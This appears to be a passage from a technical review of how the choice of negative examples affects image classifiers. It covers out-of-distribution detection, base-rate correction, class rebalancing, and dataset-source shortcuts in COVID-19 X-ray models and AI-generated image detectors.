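| CIFAR-100 | Tiny images | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
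| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | House numbers | 96.6% | 100% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5% | 63.1% | Hendrycks and colleagues |

Extra training images helped with emojis and house numbers, which look nothing like the known classes or the extra images. They barely helped with unfamiliar images that resemble the known classes, such as new kinds of scene. Training on noise cut the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise from 83% to 10%, which is chance for ten classes, but its confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at 76%.

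Content missing from the negatives may not explain every failure. Hendrycks and colleagues removed only the tiny images that appear in the CIFAR datasets, so other pictures of CIFAR-10's classes presumably remained. Training on these negatives still did not make the CIFAR-100 classifier better at rejecting CIFAR-10 images. Pictures of the classifier's own 100 classes presumably remained too, and they would have been mislabelled as negatives.

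Extra training images can also help a classifier reject classes similar to its own, if the set has many images close to those classes. With extra images from ImageNet-22K, a classifier for 200 ImageNet classes improved from 72.8% to 97.9% at rejecting the other 800. The extra images excluded those 800 classes but probably included many close relatives of them.

Dhamija and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with digits. Training on letters as the extra images made a network better at rejecting photographs, but training on photographs didn't help it reject letters. A network can tell photographs from digits using cues that letters and digits share. To tell letters from digits, it has to learn what distinguishes digits from other pen strokes, which is why hard negatives are worth searching for.

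A small experiment in 2025 shows the same limit for a background class. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network rejected bottles and cans well but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They argue that a classifier learns only the features its training task requires. Separating cats from dogs does not require learning what distinguishes both from aeroplanes, and an aeroplane may happen to share a feature that the network uses to recognise dogs.

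Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, got much better results with a network that classified apple leaves in photographs as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The extra images were 1,600 assorted ImageNet-style photographs. On flowers, the intended hard test, AUROC was 41.5% without the extra images, 82.6% with outlier exposure and 99.9% with a background class. The background class was also nearly perfect on cars and textures, although none of the extra images came from these test sets.

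These results don't contradict the failures above, because the known images covered such a narrow range. A network could reject nearly everything else by learning what an apple leaf looks like in one dataset. Pear leaves, or an apple disease missing from the five classes, would be a harder test. The advantage over outlier exposure is also uncertain. Shah trained the background-class network from general ImageNet weights, but applied outlier exposure only by fine-tuning the finished leaf classifier at a much lower learning rate. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a reject class less effective than their usual form of outlier exposure.

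Training for low confidence on unfamiliar images can also make a classifier less accurate on the classes it knows. In Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the error rate on ordinary photographs rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%. But Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the known classes, such as those with noise or a different style. A classifier should still recognise a car in fog, for example, even though the image is unlike those it was trained on.

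### Current methods and models

Researchers are still developing outlier exposure. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, learn two sets of typical variations in a network's features, one from the known images and one from the extra images. They then approximate a new image's features with each set and compare the errors:

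S = (error with the extra images' set) − (error with the known images' set)

A high S means the image looks familiar. An image unlike both groups would have large errors with both sets, so its S would be near zero, which might still be low enough for rejection. But it would pass if its features vary in the same ways as those of the known classes. Shen and colleagues describe the extra images as a stand-in for an open world that isn't available during training, so the choice of those images still matters.

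Other researchers prefer not to use extra images. *GAFD-CC* (2025) argues that these images can bias a model towards the kinds of outlier it has already seen. *BootOOD* (2025) warns that even carefully chosen images may not match the fine distinctions between closely related classes.

Larger models handle unfamiliar images better, but the improvement with size is slow. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with methods that treat low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar image. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, the networks wrongly accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. A familiar image can also produce low confidence if it contains several objects that the network could name. The AUROC for telling such images from unfamiliar ones was only about 60%.

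Li and colleagues also examined DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network trained on internet-scale data. Even a linear classifier trained on examples of both groups fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC when separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes. A nonlinear classifier, or one that used earlier layers of the network, might do better, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this error irreducible. But the result does show that the difficulty isn't only a matter of choosing the right threshold.

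Vision-language models also have trouble with unfamiliar images. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 40,000 object-category pairs in which the object is unlike typical training examples. Current models did notably worse on these pairs, even for common categories. This failure differs from accepting a non-target, but a user who rejects everything unfamiliar would also lose these objects.

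### Problems with the benchmarks

Some of the older sets of "unfamiliar" images contain known classes, which inflates the error rates. *ICONIC-444* (2026) lists examples from the ImageNet benchmarks, such as hayfields when "hay" is a known class, and aeroplanes in pictures of the sky. Conversely, scores can be too high when a model has already trained on the supposedly unfamiliar images. This may affect ImageNet-OOD, which comes from ImageNet-21k, a common source of training data for modern networks.

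The familiar images have errors too. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that a recent relabelling project gave 2,597 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images none of the 1,000 class labels. Benchmarks treat all 50,000 as familiar, so they penalize a detector for correctly rejecting a photo of a fish that isn't in any class.

Mistakes in building a test can make a detector look worse than chance. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test on documents in which the familiar data included a class that was supposed to be unseen. AUROC for that class was 32.6%, and it rose to 91.1% once the familiar data excluded it. A check of 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets flagged only one, and that pair was hard for other reasons, so this mistake doesn't explain the poor results on the usual benchmarks.

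## Training with the wrong proportion of negatives

Torralba and Efros warned that negative sets can be unbalanced as well as unrepresentative. A car classifier's negatives may include vans, empty streets, faces and everything else it will be run on, but too many or too few of them relative to the cars. The proportions among the negatives can also be wrong, with thousands of blank walls and only a handful of vans.

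### How the base rate changes a score

In the formula for the ideal classifier, the odds that an image is positive are the product of two numbers:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio, p₊(x) / p₋(x), is how many times as common images like x are among positives as among negatives. The prior odds, π / (1 − π), are the number of positives per negative.

The whole-image classifiers of 2011 learned from 500 positives and 2,000 negatives, so their prior odds were 0.25. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4, which implies a likelihood ratio of 4 / 0.25 = 16. Suppose such a classifier is used with a camera that records one car image for every 1,000 others. The likelihood ratio is still 16, but the posterior odds are 16 / 1,000, a probability of about 1.6%. The score of 0.8 is about 50 times the correct probability, even though the image is of a familiar kind and 0.8 was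 correct for the training set.

For this camera, an image is more likely than not to show a car only if its likelihood ratio is above 1,000, which corresponds to a training score of 0.996. A user who keeps the usual threshold of 0.5 accepts any image with a likelihood ratio above 4.

### Precision and average precision at different ratios

Precision depends on the ratio too. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes it as

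precision = recall / (recall + FPR / r)

where r is the number of positives per negative in the test set and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of negatives that the classifier wrongly accepts. With 90% recall and an FPR of 1%, precision is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.04) = 96% at a ratio of 1:4, but 0.90 / (0.90 + 10) = 8% at 1:1,000.

In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on real images. Teams in their RARE25 challenge had to detect early neoplasia (abnormal growth that can become cancer) in pictures of the oesophagus. The test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with neoplasia, a ratio of about 7:1. The organisers also resampled the neoplasia images 1,000 times to get a ratio of 100:1, which they expect in routine surveillance. At 90% recall, the winning program's precision was 32% on the full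 test set and 3.5% at 100:1. Starting from the 32%, Williams's formula predicts a precision of 3.3% at 100:1.

Average precision (AP) also falls. The winning program's area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to AP, was 0.822 on the full test set. At 100:1, the best score by any team was 0.532, from a different program. The winning program came first on this measure in fewer than 1% of the resampled test sets. The order may have changed because a program that gives a few negatives very high scores loses little at 7:1 but a lot at 100:1.

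So AP scores can't be compared between test sets with different ratios of negatives to positives, which is why Torralba and Efros kept the number of test negatives at 20,000 when they pooled the negatives of six datasets. Using six times as many would have lowered AP even if the new negatives were no harder. Suppose a test set contains ten cars, and five of the dataset's own negatives score above the ninth-ranked car. Precision at that car is 9/14, or 64%. With six times as many similar negatives, 30 would score above it, and precision would fall to 9/39, or 23%.

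Researchers can also recalculate precision as if every test set had the same ratio. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) gives a formula for this. On credit card data with 0.17% fraud, the formula's results agreed with those from discarding negatives at random. But the recalculation requires a precise FPR. If a classifier accepts none of 1,000 test negatives, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows a true FPR as high as 0.3%. At 90% recall and a ratio of 1:1,000, its precision could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) therefore recommends building a test set that measures recall and FPR precisely, then calculating precision for each ratio of interest.

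### Correcting for a different base rate

A change of base rate multiplies the odds of every image by the same factor, so users can correct for it without retraining:

corrected odds = odds × [π_use / (1 − π_use)] / [π_train / (1 − π_train)]

For the score of 0.8, this gives 4 × 0.001 / 0.25 = 0.016, as before. With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each class's probability by the class's share in use divided by its share in training, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The correction doesn't change the order of the images, so it can't raise the 3.5% precision in RARE25. It only makes the probabilities accurate, which helps a user choose a threshold.

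Often nobody knows the base rate in use. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate it from unlabelled images:

1. Start with the training base rate.
2. Correct the score of every new image, using the current estimate of the base rate.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate, and return to step 2 until it stops changing.

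Suppose 20% of a car classifier's training images showed cars. The classifier gives a score of 0.8 to 80% of cars and 5% of other images, and 0.05 to everything else. If 2% of a new camera's images show a car, then 6.5% of all its images score 0.8. The average score is 0.099, so the estimated share of cars drops from 20% to 9.9%. Further rounds lower it to 6.2%, then 4.6%, and it eventually settles at the correct 2%.

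Saerens and colleagues tested the method on three medical datasets. They trained networks on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and made 20% of the test cases positive.

| Dataset | Estimated base rate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, estimated base rate | Accuracy, true base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
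| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

These base rates are much higher than 0.1%. On artificial data with a true base rate of 10%, the method's estimate was 14.7%. An error of 4.7 points would make it useless for a camera with cars in only 0.1% of its images.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues tested a correction on 30 medical image tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023). They varied the test sets until the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. Without correction, the networks' probabilities became less accurate as the ratio moved away from the balanced data used in development. Temperature scaling, a popular remedy that divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, was not enough. The error stayed close to zero when the researchers also added a constant to each class's raw score, fitted using the expected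 base rates. Adding the constant multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The correction reduced wrong decisions by 25% on average.

### When the kinds of negative change too

Correcting the scores and estimating the base rate both require p₊(x) and p₋(x) to be the same in use as in training. For p₋(x), this means the negatives must be of the same kinds, in the same proportions to one another. The tests by Saerens and colleagues and by Godau and colleagues met this condition by design, because they changed the base rate by leaving out examples from the same datasets.

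Suppose the car classifier with two scores is moved to a road with more vans, where the share of images without cars that score 0.8 rises from 5% to 10%. The true base rate is still 2%, and 11.4% of all images now score 0.8. The estimation method attributes the extra high scores to cars and estimates a base rate of 8.5%. It then corrects the score of 0.8 to 60%, but only 14% of those images show a car. Even with the true base rate, the correction would give 25%.

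One possible solution is to track each kind of negative separately. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* describes a method that divides each class into subclasses and uses unlabelled data to estimate how common each one has become. If vans were a subclass of the negatives, the method could in principle detect that there were more of them. It would still fail for a kind of negative that was missing from the training set. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the base rate change by a different amount in each group, such as each age group, but it assumes that a disease has the same symptoms in patients of the same age. The simpler assumption remains in use, for example in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026).

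### Rebalancing the training set on purpose

Many practitioners deliberately train with an unrealistic ratio of negatives to positives because they worry that the classifier will otherwise ignore a rare class. They may discard negatives (undersampling), duplicate positives (oversampling), or use SMOTE, which creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. The data were mostly tables of measurements, not images. Rebalancing to 1:1 didn't improve the ranking of patients overall, and it made the predicted probabilities worse. In one dataset, 11.1% of patients had coronary artery disease. The paper measured a logistic regression model's predictions with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability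 and the outcome, so lower is better. The model scored 0.089 on the original data and about 0.20 after any of the three methods. Predicting 11.1% for every patient would have scored 0.099.

The wrong ratio seems to explain nearly all of this error. Rebalancing raised the prior odds from 0.125 to 1, so the log odds should need a correction of ln 0.125 = −2.08. Andersen and colleagues measured −2.08 after oversampling, −2.12 after undersampling and −2.05 after SMOTE. The standard correction should therefore have fixed these models, but the study didn't test it.

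SMOTE doesn't always produce the expected shift. In a diabetes dataset with 4% positives, the expected correction was −3.18. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, needed a correction of −3.27 after oversampling but only −1.81 after SMOTE, so the standard correction would have made the SMOTE model's probabilities too low.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the standard base-rate correction after SMOTE on five datasets. The average gap between predicted probabilities and the actual share of positives was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. Liu argues that interpolation changes what the positives look like, which breaks the assumption behind the correction. However, the same kind of model had a gap of 0.082 without SMOTE, so most of the error had another cause that the correction couldn't fix. Fitting a new mapping from scores to probabilities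 on held-out, labelled cases reduced the gap to 0.026.

Giving the rare class more weight in training, without changing the data, did less harm in Liu's tests. It raised the average gap from 0.052 to 0.058, while undersampling raised it to 0.186. Few researchers would have noticed such a difference. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) examined 71 empirical studies of SMOTE, and none of them reported how accurate the probabilities were. The review also cites a 2025 simulation study in which recalibration did not always repair the damage, so Liu's good results with recalibration may not apply everywhere.

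### Common negatives and rare confusable ones

Even when the overall ratio is right, common negatives can outweigh the rare ones that a classifier is likely to get wrong. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Equalization Loss for Long-Tailed Object Recognition* that, under the usual training penalty, each negative pushes the classifier's raw score down with a force equal to the probability p that the classifier predicts, while each positive pushes it up with a force of 1 − p.

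Suppose 2,000 negatives consist of 1,980 walls and skies that score 0.02 and 20 vans that score 0.7. The walls and skies exert a total force of 1,980 × 0.02 = 39.6 on the score, and the vans exert 20 × 0.7 = 14. Most of the force therefore comes from images that the classifier already rejects. A large network can still learn to reject both kinds of image after enough training, so the problem should be worse for simple classifiers and short training runs.

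Giving each van ten times the weight raises the vans' force to 140. But it also divides the odds of "car" by about ten for any image that could be either a car or a van, so the classifier will miss more cars that look like vans. A base-rate correction can't reverse this, because it multiplies the odds for every image by the same factor.

Adding more of the rare negatives has a similar effect to giving them more weight, and it also provides new examples. The closest thing to a measurement of this remedy is the gains that Lee and colleagues got from scenes without the object, such as rails without trains.

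### Rare classes as negatives for everything else

Detectors with many categories can have the opposite problem, in which a rare class gets too many negatives. An image region that shows a sheep is a negative for every category except sheep. In LVIS, which has more than 1,000 categories, some categories have ten training images or fewer. Suppose a detector scores 5 objects from one of these categories at 0.1 for that category, and 50,000 objects from other categories at 0.001. The gradients from the negatives, which lower the category's scores, add up to 50, while those from the positives, which raise them, add up to 4.5. The detector may then give low scores even to real examples of the category.

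*Equalization Loss v2* (2020) reports the same imbalance in real detectors. The ratio of positive to negative gradients was close to 1 for frequent categories and close to 0 for rare ones.

Tan and colleagues reduced the imbalance by ignoring some of the negatives. In their method, the penalty for category j on an image region has the weight

w_j = 1 − E × T_j × (1 − y_j)

E is 1 if the region shows an object and 0 if it is background. T_j is 1 if category j is below a frequency limit, here about 100 training images, and y_j is 1 if the region shows an object of category j. So a sheep no longer counts as a negative for a rare category, but a patch of grass does. Without the background negatives, the detector would not learn to reject any region as a rare category, and would produce many false positives. The method also keeps a negative if LVIS's annotators confirmed that the category is absent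 from the image.

| AP on LVIS | Ordinary training | Some negatives ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Rare categories (1–10 images) | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| Common categories (11–100 images) | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| Frequent categories (over 100 images) | 25.4 | 25.1 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the detector learned better features for rare objects. Part of the gain may have come simply from higher scores for those objects. Uniformly low scores wouldn't reduce a category's AP by themselves, but the detector kept only the 300 highest-scoring boxes in each image, across all categories, so correct boxes for rare categories may have been dropped because their scores were too low.

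Ignoring negatives from all other objects also removes some that the detector needs. *Adaptive Class Suppression Loss for Long-Tail Object Detection* (2021) gives the example of eye masks, a rare category, and sunglasses, a frequent one. If sunglasses no longer count as negatives for "eye mask", the detector gets less training in telling them apart. The paper proposes adaptively choosing which negatives to ignore, instead of dividing the categories into rare and frequent in advance.

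## Negatives collected from a different source than the positives

When a dataset's negatives come from a different source than its positives, a classifier can tell the two apart by recognising the hospital, the camera or the file format instead of what it is meant to detect. This can happen even if the negatives are varied and in the right proportions.

Suppose a marker of a certain style appears on 90% of hospital A's X-rays and 1% of hospital B's, and has nothing to do with any disease. Its effect on the ideal classifier depends on what each hospital supplies:

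- If all the positives come from A and all the negatives from B, the marker multiplies the odds of disease by 0.90 / 0.01 = 90.
- If A supplies 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, the marker appears on 72% of positives and 19% of negatives, and multiplies the odds by 3.8.
- If A supplies the same share of both, the marker doesn't change the odds.

In the 80/20 case, researchers can correct the imbalance by giving A's negatives and B's positives four times the weight, so that each hospital has an equal share of both classes. They can't do this in the first case, because A has no negatives and B has no positives. They also can't train the network to ignore everything that reveals the hospital, because in that dataset the signs of disease reveal it too.

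### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, many research groups built systems to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Images of the new disease were scarce, so the groups often took positives from one collection and negatives from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reconstructed a typical system to find out what it had learned. The positives came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The negatives were 112,120 X-rays from a single hospital in the United States.

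Some models were trained on X-rays of children and then used on adults. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* reports that these models predicted whether the patient was a child, not whether the patient had COVID-19. That shortcut works if all the children in the training data have the same label.

DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset that they expected to have fewer shortcuts. Its negatives came from one hospital in Valencia and its positives from several hospitals in the same regional system. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 99% on new images from the same sources. On the other dataset, their AUROC fell to 76% or 70%, depending on which dataset they were trained on. Guessing scores 50%, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance in the first case and 60% in the second.

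The Valencia result shows that taking the positives and negatives from the same region isn't enough. About 58% of the positives but only 5% of the negatives were taken with the beam passing from front to back, a view that hospitals often use for patients too ill for the standard one. By the formula for the ideal classifier, that view alone would multiply the odds of COVID-19 by about 12.

#### How the researchers exposed the shortcuts

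DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the edges of the image, arrows added for publication, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

They then edited the images to test whether these features mattered. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the side markers between the positive and the negative. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even for the negative image, and fell by a factor of almost 280 for the positive. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positives, raised the odds several hundredfold. These few edited images show that such features can strongly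 affect the result, but not how often they decide it.

The researchers also trained a program to make negatives look like positives and vice versa. It changed the lungs roughly as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class. The networks therefore had access to real signs of disease as well as easier clues.

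The drop between datasets may have other causes. The X-rays in scientific papers may show unusually clear cases, while the Valencia images were labeled from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs looked normal. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Simpler networks did no better. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a similar failure on unseen sources, but is more cautious about the cause because the images had undergone unknown processing. It suggests comparing X-rays of the same patient from two sources.

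Even the scores of 70% and 76% may be too high, because a test at a new hospital reveals only the shortcuts that stop working there. Patient position differed between positives and negatives in a similar way in both datasets, so a network could use it as a shortcut in both.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check for shortcuts without data from a second hospital. Each "detective" is a classifier for one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If it can separate a dataset's positives from its negatives, the dataset contains that shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each predicted the label in COVIDx, an early open dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Passing this check doesn't rule out other shortcuts, such as patient position.

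*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) reviewed the wider literature on COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. Of the 2,212 studies found, 61 passed the quality screening, and none of their models was of potential clinical use, because of flaws in method, biases or both. Such models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, since doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests.

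DeGrave and Janizek mainly recommend that every institution in a study supply both positives and negatives, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. As with hospitals A and B, the images still need reweighting if an institution's share of the positives differs from its share of the negatives.

### Comparing patients with healthy people

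Medical researchers knew about a related problem long before they used neural networks. The easiest way to evaluate a diagnostic test is to compare its results in people known to have the disease with its results in healthy volunteers. But doctors use the test on people with symptoms, many of whom have another illness that can look similar.

In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (1999), Lijmer, Mol and colleagues measured the effect by comparing studies' diagnostic odds ratios. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. Studies that recruited patients and controls separately reported ratios about three times as high as those from studies of an ordinary clinical population.

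For example, a test that detects 80% of cases and gives false alarms for 10% of other people has an odds ratio of (80/20) / (10/90) = 36. If the true ratio is 12 and the test still detects 80% of cases, it gives false alarms for 25% of other people.

Healthy controls can inflate accuracy even if they come from the same hospital and machine as the patients, because they don't have the illnesses that cause false alarms. The American negatives in the COVID-19 study had the opposite problem, since they included patients with many other chest conditions but came from a different place than the positives.

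### File formats in AI-image detection

Detectors of AI-generated images have a similar problem. Their positives are generated images, or fakes, and their negatives are real photographs. GenImage, a large benchmark for these detectors, takes its photographs from ImageNet and its fakes from eight image generators. The photographs are JPEG files, a format that discards fine detail to save space and leaves traces in the pixels. The fakes are PNG files, which discard nothing. Each generator also produces images of one fixed size, while the photographs vary in size.

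Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, tested whether detectors trained on GenImage use these differences. When they saved the fakes as high-quality JPEGs, the detectors classified many of them as real, and average accuracy was 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Compression might have caused this by destroying the traces that generators leave, so they also compressed real photographs, which have no such traces. A detector trained on fakes from the generator Midjourney classified 80% of uncompressed face photographs as real, 95% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. The detector was evidently using compression marks as evidence that an image was real.

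Image size also affected the detectors, which did worst on photographs about as large as the fakes they had trained on. A network can still detect differences in original size after every image is resized to the same dimensions, because resizing leaves traces like those that help networks tell datasets apart.

#### Removing the differences

Grommelt and colleagues first removed only the format difference. They trained detectors on photographs saved at JPEG quality 96, the most common setting in ImageNet, and on fakes saved at the same quality. Accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on test images compressed at quality 95, but only from 51% to 55% on those compressed more heavily, at quality 60. Detectors became only slightly better at recognising fakes from other generators.

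They then matched size as well, keeping only photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side and using fakes of 512 by 512 pixels. They also balanced the number of real and fake images in each ImageNet class. These changes cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, yet average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another. The gains came from matching format, size and class balance together.

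As expected, some scores fell once the shortcut was removed. Detectors trained on fakes from Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on fakes from Wukong. Both generators produce images 512 pixels wide, and the detectors had apparently been recognising fakes partly by that size.

Removing the format difference also helped with other generators, though the reason is less obvious because every GenImage fake was a PNG. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that generators trained on JPEG photographs imitate compression traces. A detector might then learn to distinguish one generator's imitation from real compression traces, which wouldn't necessarily work for another generator.

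#### Bias and lack of robustness

A drop in accuracy on compressed images doesn't prove that a detector has learned a shortcut, because compression also destroys useful evidence. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) separates the two explanations by checking how each image's score changes. Scores for real and fake images should move towards 0.5 from opposite sides if compression destroys evidence, but in the same direction if the detector uses compression as a clue.

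They showed this with 800 photographs and 800 fakes of similar scenes, and trained the same kind of detector in three ways. The table shows the average change in score when they compressed the test images by varying amounts. A score of 0 means real and 1 means fake.

| Training images | Change for real images | Change for fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds compressed at random | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only the real images compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 |
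| Only the fakes compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 |

Compression made all images look real to the detector when only the training photographs were JPEGs, and fake when only the training fakes were. This is better evidence than a comparison of two benchmarks, because the pictures stayed the same and only their processing changed. The usual robustness test compresses real and fake images equally and reports accuracy, so it would have given the second and third detectors similar scores.

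### Format bias in test sets

Matching the file type and dimensions can still leave a clue to an image's source. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 1,000 real faces and 1,000 generated ones, all JPEGs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A JPEG's header includes a table of numbers that sets how coarsely the file stores each level of detail. In the first 250 images of each class, all the real faces shared one table and all the generated faces shared another, so a program could sort those 500 images perfectly from the tables alone.

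The best detector in that study had an AUROC of 99.6% on the faces but did no better than chance on a second test set of 80 screenshots. Either it had relied on compression traces that the screenshots lacked, or it could not handle the new kind of image. Singh and colleagues had not yet saved all the faces with the same table and scored them again, which would help decide between these explanations. They found the flaw only after their main experiments, when a reviewer asked about it.

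Format differences can distort results even for detectors that were never trained on the benchmark. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested a method that passes an image through part of an existing generator and measures how much it changes, on the theory that fakes change less. On 1,500 images from GenImage, one version's AUROC rose from 74.0% to 76.2% after heavy compression, although damaging the images should not make them easier to judge.

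The photographs were already JPEGs, so further compression could affect them differently from the PNG fakes. When Zhou and Wang saved every image at the same high quality before compressing it further, the rise under compression shrank from 2.2 points to 1.1. Nearly all of the remaining rise came from one generator, BigGAN, whose small images respond unusually to compression. A second version of the method lost accuracy under compression, as expected, both before and after the correction. The correction changed AUROC on uncompressed images by only about one point, so here the format difference mainly distorted the claims about robustness.

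### Rebuilding fakes from real photographs

Instead of correcting one difference at a time, researchers can make the fakes from the real photographs. Many current generators are latent diffusion models. They compose an image as a compact set of numbers, called a latent, by removing noise step by step, and a decoder then turns the latent into pixels. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and restore it. A matched training set uses only the autoencoder:

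1. Take a real photograph, and trim or pad it so that its sides suit the autoencoder.
2. Compress the photograph into a latent.
3. Decode the latent without changing it. The result looks almost the same as the photograph, but contains the decoder's traces.
4. Save both images in the same format and at the same size, and label the original real and the copy fake.
5. Train the detector on many such pairs.

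Both images in a pair show the same dog on the same sofa, in the same size and format, so a detector can't use any of these to tell them apart. A generator with the same decoder passes every image through it as the final step, so a detector that learns the decoder's traces should also recognise that generator's images.

This method has several variants. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses generated versions of each photograph, including some in which only the background is new. DDA (2025) also matches the images' frequencies (how much fine and coarse detail they contain), because a copy can look right and still differ from its original in fine detail. A looser approach has a program describe each photograph in words and gives the description to a generator, which matches the photograph's subject but not its processing.

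Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, compared matched and unmatched methods. They compressed the fakes in GenImage and two other benchmarks so that detectors could no longer identify them by format. On GenImage, the unmatched detectors NPR and SAFE then scored 51.5% and 50.3%, about chance, while the matched detector DDA scored 91.7%.

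DDA also did much better than the best unmatched detector on WildRF, a collection of real and fake images from social networks, scoring 90.3% compared with 63.5%. Not all of this gain came from matching, because DDA also builds on DINOv2. DRCT, which trains on photographs rebuilt by a full diffusion process, scored only 51.6%, so training on rebuilt photographs doesn't guarantee good results.

### When every fake comes from one generator

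The main objection to matched sets is that they make the positives too narrow. If every training fake has passed through one autoencoder, the detector learns that autoencoder's traces and may classify a fake from a different kind of generator as real. Li and colleagues call this artefact bias. The problem is clearest with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of generators that don't share the autoencoder's decoder and are trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real.

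They respond by adding a second kind of matched fake. They shrink each photograph to a quarter of its width and height, then enlarge it again with SRGAN, a GAN built for enlarging images. This leaves different traces but keeps the subject, size and format. They then train one detector on each kind of fake and a small network that combines the two detectors. In the table, the first two columns of scores are averages over images from nine GANs and from nine diffusion and other recent generators. The last column is an average over eleven other benchmarks. All scores are percentages.

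| Detector | Training fakes | GANs | Diffusion | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FatFormer | Not matched | 96.7 | 64.5 | 59.6 |
| Aligned | Autoencoder | 64.8 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| DDA with DINOv2 | Autoencoder | 72.5 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Combined, with DINOv2 | Autoencoder and SRGAN | 89.8 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| DDA with DINOv3 | Autoencoder | 89.2 | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| Combined, with DINOv3 | Autoencoder and SRGAN | 94.1 | 95.1 | 94.3 |

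With DINOv2, the second kind of fake raised accuracy on GAN images by 17 points and hardly changed it on diffusion images, which supports the objection. But replacing DINOv2 with the newer DINOv3 network helped DDA almost as much, without any new fakes. So the network strongly affects how much a narrow set of fakes limits a detector. The benefit was also uneven, since the combined detector scored 87.9% on Chameleon, a set of fakes that had fooled people, while DDA with DINOv3 scored 90.8%.

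Mixing both kinds of fake in one training set did not work consistently. Li and colleagues argue that the changes to the network that help with one kind of fake harm its performance on the other. Their own measurements support this only weakly, since the two sets of changes pointed in opposing directions in 14 of 50 batches and were almost unrelated on average. Combining two separately trained detectors may work better for other reasons, such as having more trainable parts.

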